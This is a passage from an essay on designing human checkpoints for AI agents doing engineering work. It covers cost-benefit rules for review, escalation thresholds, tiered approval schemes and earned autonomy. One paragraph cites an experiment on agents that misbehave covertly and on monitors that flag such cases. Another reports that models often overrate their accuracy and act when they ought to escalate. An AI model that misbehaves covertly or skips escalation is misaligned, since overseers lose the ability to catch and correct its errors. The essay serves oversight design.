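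Reversibility also depends on what other people do with the result. An engineer can correct a load of 490 N in a solver file within seconds, but the correction comes too late once the workshop has built from the design. A firm should judge a step's reversibility by the decisions that will rely on its result, not by how easily someone can edit the file.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) separates two reasons to involve a person, serious consequences and unclear intent. If the consequences are serious, the person approves or refuses a proposed action. If the intent is unclear, the agent needs an answer before it does the work, because it may otherwise spend hours on the wrong bracket. If little depends on the answer, as with the position of a label on a drawing, the agent can choose and record its choice.

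Software can detect some new cases. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. For brackets, the harness could stop when a load, material or thickness falls outside the range of earlier jobs. That check would miss a bracket that is within the usual range but is going into a room that workers hose down every night.

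*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises placing checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. After an irreversible step, a reviewer can only document what happened. Early review also helps when the work can still be corrected. If an agent's plan goes beyond the request, someone who reads only the finished work will find the problem after the agent has built everything on that plan.

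### When does a checkpoint pay for itself?

A checkpoint is worth its cost, on average, when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and c is the cost of the review. The figures below are illustrative. The $400 review stands for two hours of an engineer's time at $200 an hour.

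| Review | p | d | L | Average loss avoided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final design, careful reviewer | 2% | 70% | $500,000 | $7,000 | $400 |
| Final design, inattentive reviewer | 2% | 5% | $500,000 | $500 | $400 |
| Change to the mesh | 10% | 90% | $50 | $4.50 | $20 |

The careful review is clearly worthwhile, and the inattentive one barely is. The 5 percent figure is plausible, since Anthropic's testers refused about that share of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Mesh errors are five times as likely and the reviewer catches nearly all of them, but the mesh review still isn't worthwhile because the agent can rerun the simulation if a mesh change goes wrong.

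Reviewers also reject some correct designs. Suppose they reject 10 percent of them, and each wrong rejection costs $1,000 in repeated work and delay. That adds an average of 0.98 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $98 to the cost of each review. The inattentive review then costs $498 and avoids $500.

Software checks reduce the value of a later review. If they find and repair 80 percent of the errors, the error rate p falls from 2 to 0.4 percent, and a reviewer who catches 70 percent of the rest still avoids $1,400 in expected losses per design. But errors that get past software may be harder for people to see. If the reviewer catches only 20 percent of them, the review avoids $400 per design, which just covers its cost.

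Software can instead decide which work a reviewer sees. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a cheap screening model passes suspicious drafts to a more expensive language model for review. The share of all drafts that contain an error and never get that review is

π(1 − r),

where π is the share of drafts with an error and r is the share of those errors that the screen detects. With π = 2 percent and r = 80 percent, one draft in 250 goes through with an error. A firm could accept that for mesh changes. For the final bracket design, it would mean an average loss of $2,000 per design.

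### Where the calculation breaks down

A firm often doesn't know p, the agent's error rate. Planted errors can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but not how many the agent makes, because the firm chose how many to plant. *Jev-LiteMAS* notes that the agent's error rate has to be measured on real work.

The firm can still calculate how small p would have to be for the review to stop paying:

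p = c / (d × L) = 400 / (0.7 × 500,000) ≈ 0.11 percent,

or one design in 875. An engineer who can't say whether the agent's error rate is 1 or 5 percent can still doubt that it is below one in 875, and that is enough to justify the review.

Rare catastrophes are harder to handle. If an error would cost $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance, the average loss is $1,000. If the chance is really one in 10,000, the average loss is $100,000. A firm with a few hundred completed jobs can't use its own records to tell which chance is right. The average also doesn't show that a firm can absorb many losses of $1,000 but may not survive one of $1 billion.

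If L includes only the firm's own losses, the calculation omits harm to third parties. The firm saves $400 by skipping the review, while the people under the hoist bear part of the risk. Assigning a high dollar value to injuries helps, but it doesn't replace the consent of the people at risk or a legal duty to have a qualified engineer take responsibility.

The rule also treats each checkpoint separately, but every extra prompt can make a reviewer less attentive to the others. A sensible order is to set the checkpoints that safety and the law require, then use the calculation for the rest, and finally check whether the reviewers can handle the total.

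### Can the agent decide when to ask?

An agent could apply the same rule itself and ask for help only when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that with well-calibrated confidence and a person who always gives the right answer, the agent should hand over the decision when its chance of being right is below

1 − c / L.

If an error costs four times as much as asking a person, an agent should proceed without asking only when it is more than 75 percent sure it is right. For the bracket, where a review costs $400 and an error costs $500,000, that threshold is 99.92 percent. An agent would need to distinguish a 99.9 percent chance of being right from a 99.99 percent chance, and nothing in the earlier studies of stated confidence suggests that agents can do this.

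DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model received a hint with a known accuracy, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to do either. For GPT-5-mini this was 53 percent, so it usually acted even when accuracy was barely above chance. Two other models tended to pass the decision to a person however accurate the hint was.

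Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65 percent of the time, which rose to 87 percent when the researchers told it that the penalty for an error was four times that for asking and also let it reason longer. They then trained a small Qwen model to do the calculation explicitly. Given a hint about accuracy, it chose correctly in almost every case. Without the hint, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84 percent. The eight models tested are smaller or older than today's best, which may judge their own accuracy better.

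The calculation is easy to move into the harness, but someone still has to supply a reliable estimate of p. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, trains a separate model to estimate whether a language model's answer is right. It then uses cases with known answers to choose the threshold, counting both the cost of missed errors and the reviewers' wages. An engineering firm would need many past designs with confirmed errors to do the same.

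An agent's own requests for help are still useful alongside planned checkpoints. Luo and Leon-Garcia allow a review to start at points the designers fixed in advance, when the agent asks for one, or when the program coordinating the agents detects a problem such as rising costs. An agent that never asks will still stop at the fixed points.

### How do published schemes divide the work?

Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), an agent passes a decision to a person if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the budget it may spend by itself. Even a confident agent therefore has to ask before an irreversible action.

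AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design guidance, adds a middle tier in which the agent acts and notifies an operator. The work continues whether or not anyone responds, much as it does at a witness point in construction.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) starts with fixed rules. The harness blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else, including actions nobody anticipated, to a person.

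IMDA also describes how Dayos, an automation company, handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe an error would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review every step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

| Scheme | The agent acts alone | A person decides | The agent may not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roitman | Confident, reversible and within budget | Any of the three conditions fails | No separate tier |
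| AWS | Low risk and reversible; at medium risk, it also notifies an operator | High risk or irreversible | No separate tier |
| Huang and Zhou | A rule allows it | No rule covers it | A rule forbids it |
| Dayos | 60% of requests, such as password resets | 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems | 10%, such as changes to live systems or permissions |

Dayos checks a sample of the automatic tier every two weeks. In the middle tier, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve before anything changes. Keeping the agent out of the top tier avoids relying on a tired reviewer for the most dangerous actions.

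IMDA's list of approval triggers covers high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A user might, for example, require approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

Like Claude Code's auto mode, these schemes mostly classify actions, so they could treat changing the load from 4.9 kN to 490 N as a quick, reversible edit. To catch this change, the firm has to classify the load as a protected value, which the agent may read but may change only with approval.

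People can approve actions one at a time, monitor a run and step in, review a batch of results, or have a second AI system select the cases that need attention. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehave covertly. Sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15 percent compared with spreading their attention over everything. That gain came at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which would produce 10,000 needless reviews in a million harmless actions.

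A firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. IMDA recommends refusing the action if supervisors are unreachable or if no approval policy covers it. For the bracket, the safe default is to leave the drawing unreleased.

### The eight bracket steps

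| Step | Left to the agent | Checked by software | Decided by a person | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Collects values and lists gaps | Every value has a source | Load, arm length, surroundings and standard | The files may not contain everything the client means |
| 2. Loads and material | Calculates forces and proposes a steel | Units, the 4.9 kN force and the 118 MPa limit | Allowance for jerks, steel and design factor | These choices set the safety margin |
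| 3. Geometry | Shapes the arm within set dimensions | Dimensions, bolt positions and clearances | Only a request to exceed the limits | Errors are cheap to undo and software can measure them |
| 4. Mesh and set-up | Builds the mesh and input file | Load, material and supports match the approved plan | How the model represents the bolts and the contact with the column | A wrong support can pass the force balance |
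| 5. Solving | Runs the solver and repairs crashes | Convergence, time and cost | Only a repair that changes the load, material or supports | Most failures are loud, and reruns are cheap |
| 6. Reading the results | Compares designs and writes the report | Stress limit, support forces and mesh study | Whether the evidence is enough for this use | Software doesn't know what the simulation leaves out |
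| 7. Drawing | Draws the part and adds dimensions | Drawing matches the CAD model and approved values | Welds, tolerances and inspection points, as part of the release review | A correct shape can still be hard to make or inspect |
| 8. Release | Prepares the files | Revisions match and all earlier approvals exist | Sign-off by a qualified engineer | The workshop cuts steel, and people will stand under the load |

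A person decides something at most of these steps, but the agent doesn't have to stop eight times. One plan approval before step 3 can cover the requirements, the steel, the safety margin and how the model will represent the bolts. The agent then works through steps 3 to 6 alone while the harness compares the agent's files with the plan.

The second planned stop is the stage gate after step 6, and the third is the sign-off, which includes the drawing. A fourth stop occurs only if the agent needs to depart from the plan. In the graphene project, the researcher needed a separate criterion for each of the six stages because every stage added new physics. A static stress analysis of one bracket is simpler, so fewer gates can be enough.

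At the conditional stop, the reviewer needs a specific question. Jarmak recommends that each request name what is at stake, ask something the person can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide. If the solver fails with two separate bolts, the agent could ask whether it may simplify the bolt contact or should refine the mesh there first.

The harness has to record which version of the files the person approved. If the agent later makes the arm thinner, the approval of the earlier stress results should lapse. Jarmak also recommends specifying which work stops while an approval request is pending. The agent can look up standard weld symbols in the meantime, but it shouldn't run 20 simulations that depend on the answer.

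### A prototype and a live plant

Suppose the workshop will build only one bracket, load it in a test frame behind a guard until it bends, and then scrap it. An error now costs perhaps $3,000 for steel, labour and a repeated test. Even if the probability of an error (p) rises to 10 percent because the design is new, a review that catches 70 percent of errors (d) saves only $210 on average, so the full $400 review is no longer worthwhile. A half-hour review for $100 would still be worth doing if it catches at least a third of the errors.

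The stage gate after step 6 can therefore become a notification, and the test supplies the missing evidence. A person still has to decide what the test should show, because measuring the bracket's arm from the wrong face would make the test check the wrong thing. The most important safety decision now comes at the test, when someone must check the guard and clear the area before applying the load. If the firm later wants to hang a hoist from the same design, it will need the stage gate and sign-off again.

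If the agent instead works on a controller that regulates the cooling of a chemical reactor, a wrong file can cause physical harm sooner. An approval prompt may also be too slow, because a rise in temperature may need a response within seconds.

| Point in the work | Bracket for the factory | Prototype in a test frame | Live cooling controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Engineer approves load, steel and supports | Engineer approves the purpose and load of the test | Engineer approves which values the agent may read or change, and within what range |
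| After simulation | Engineer decides at a stage gate | Agent notifies the engineer and continues | Engineer reviews tests of the new code on a simulator |
| Before a physical effect | Engineer signs off the drawing | Test supervisor checks the guard and clears the area | Technician loads the code while the plant is in a safe state |
| During operation | Inspector checks the bracket periodically | Test supervisor can stop the test | Fixed limits and an independent safety trip act without waiting for anyone |

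In the plant, people mainly set limits on actions instead of deciding on each one. Luo and Leon-Garcia suggest that deterministic components, or a hybrid of these and agents, may be better for functions with strict timing or physical control. The agent can analyse temperatures and propose a new set point, but fixed code should keep the reactor cool.

Huang and Zhou describe a similar division in network operations, where an agent has five minutes to handle an alert. The agent repairs low-severity problems automatically and passes severe ones to people. In a chemical plant, even a person who receives the alert immediately may respond too slowly, so the automatic protection has to work before anyone decides.

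Refusing an agent's request is a safe default only if the existing controller can keep running without the agent. Someone therefore has to work out the safe state for each piece of equipment before connecting the agent. The agent should not have access to the safety trip in any of these arrangements.

### Should checkpoints relax as an agent's record grows?

If an agent has done a job correctly hundreds of times, approving every step wastes attention that people could spend on harder cases. Rare errors are also easy to miss, so a reviewer who has approved 300 correct meshes may add little by checking the next one. These are two reasons for earned autonomy, in which people remove checkpoints as evidence of reliable work accumulates.

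*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies this idea to one skill at a time, so an agent that draws brackets well would not automatically be allowed to release them. An agent starts by producing drafts that a person reviews in full. Later, it produces work that needs approval before it has any outside effect, and at the highest level it acts alone under monitoring. Promotion depends on the correction rate (the share of outputs in a fixed series that a person had to correct), and a person must authorise it.

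In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can read files and edit the user's own workflow without approval, but a person must approve every job submission. Letting the agent resubmit a job after a repair without approval, for example, would first require evidence that it does this reliably without human correction.

The evidence for such a promotion can be weaker than it looks. Suppose one bracket in 50 has to withstand a sideways pull, and the agent gets half of those wrong but everything else right. Its overall error rate is 1 percent, and it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 jobs without an error. It still has a 50 percent chance of getting the next bracket with a sideways pull wrong.

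A correction rate also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If an agent gets one design in 50 wrong and the reviewers catch 5 percent of the errors, they correct only one design in 1,000. The agent then has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 designs without a correction, and could be given more autonomy because the reviewers missed its errors.

Dropping a review takes much more evidence when the stakes are high. With the figures used earlier, dropping the final review makes financial sense only if the agent gets fewer than one design in 875 wrong. To be 95 percent confident of that, a firm would need about 2,600 correct designs in a row, all thoroughly checked and similar to the future work. Dropping the mesh review makes financial sense once the error rate is below 44 percent, which six correct changes in a row are enough to show.

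Updates create another difficulty, because an agent's record describes a particular model in a particular harness. *Soei* (2026) proposes that a coding agent earn one of five levels of autonomy for each class of task. The system reruns old test cases and automatically lowers the level if the results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. Rerunning past bracket jobs could rebuild much of the evidence within days, but not evidence on situations that never appeared in those jobs.

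*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets similar conditions for giving an agent more authority. Evidence doesn't count if it has expired or comes from a different situation, and skill at analysis doesn't count as evidence that an agent can act safely. For example, an agent that correctly diagnoses a slow hoist has not earned permission to change the hoist's speed. The paper leaves experiments on its rules for expanding and restoring authority to future work.

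Under Jarmak's ladder of autonomy, an agent likewise gains authority over one class of action at a time, and some actions always require approval. One firm's clean record can't justify removing those approvals, because the accident they guard against may be too rare to have happened there yet.

Withdrawing autonomy from an agent should be easier than granting it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a system in which a person must authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy, the agent can never set its own level, and lowering the level needs no one's permission. The system also monitors the reviewers. If they approve within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, it stops admitting new automated routines of that kind without review.

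On balance, earned autonomy makes sense for work that people can undo and whose errors soon become visible. After removing a checkpoint, a firm should still check a random sample in full, since otherwise the agent's track record stops growing just as the agent gains freedom. For brackets, the firm could drop the stage gate for a standard family with the same steel, supports and type of load, and with sizes within a tested range. A bracket for a sideways pull would still go through the full process, and every bracket that carries a load above people would still need a sign-off.
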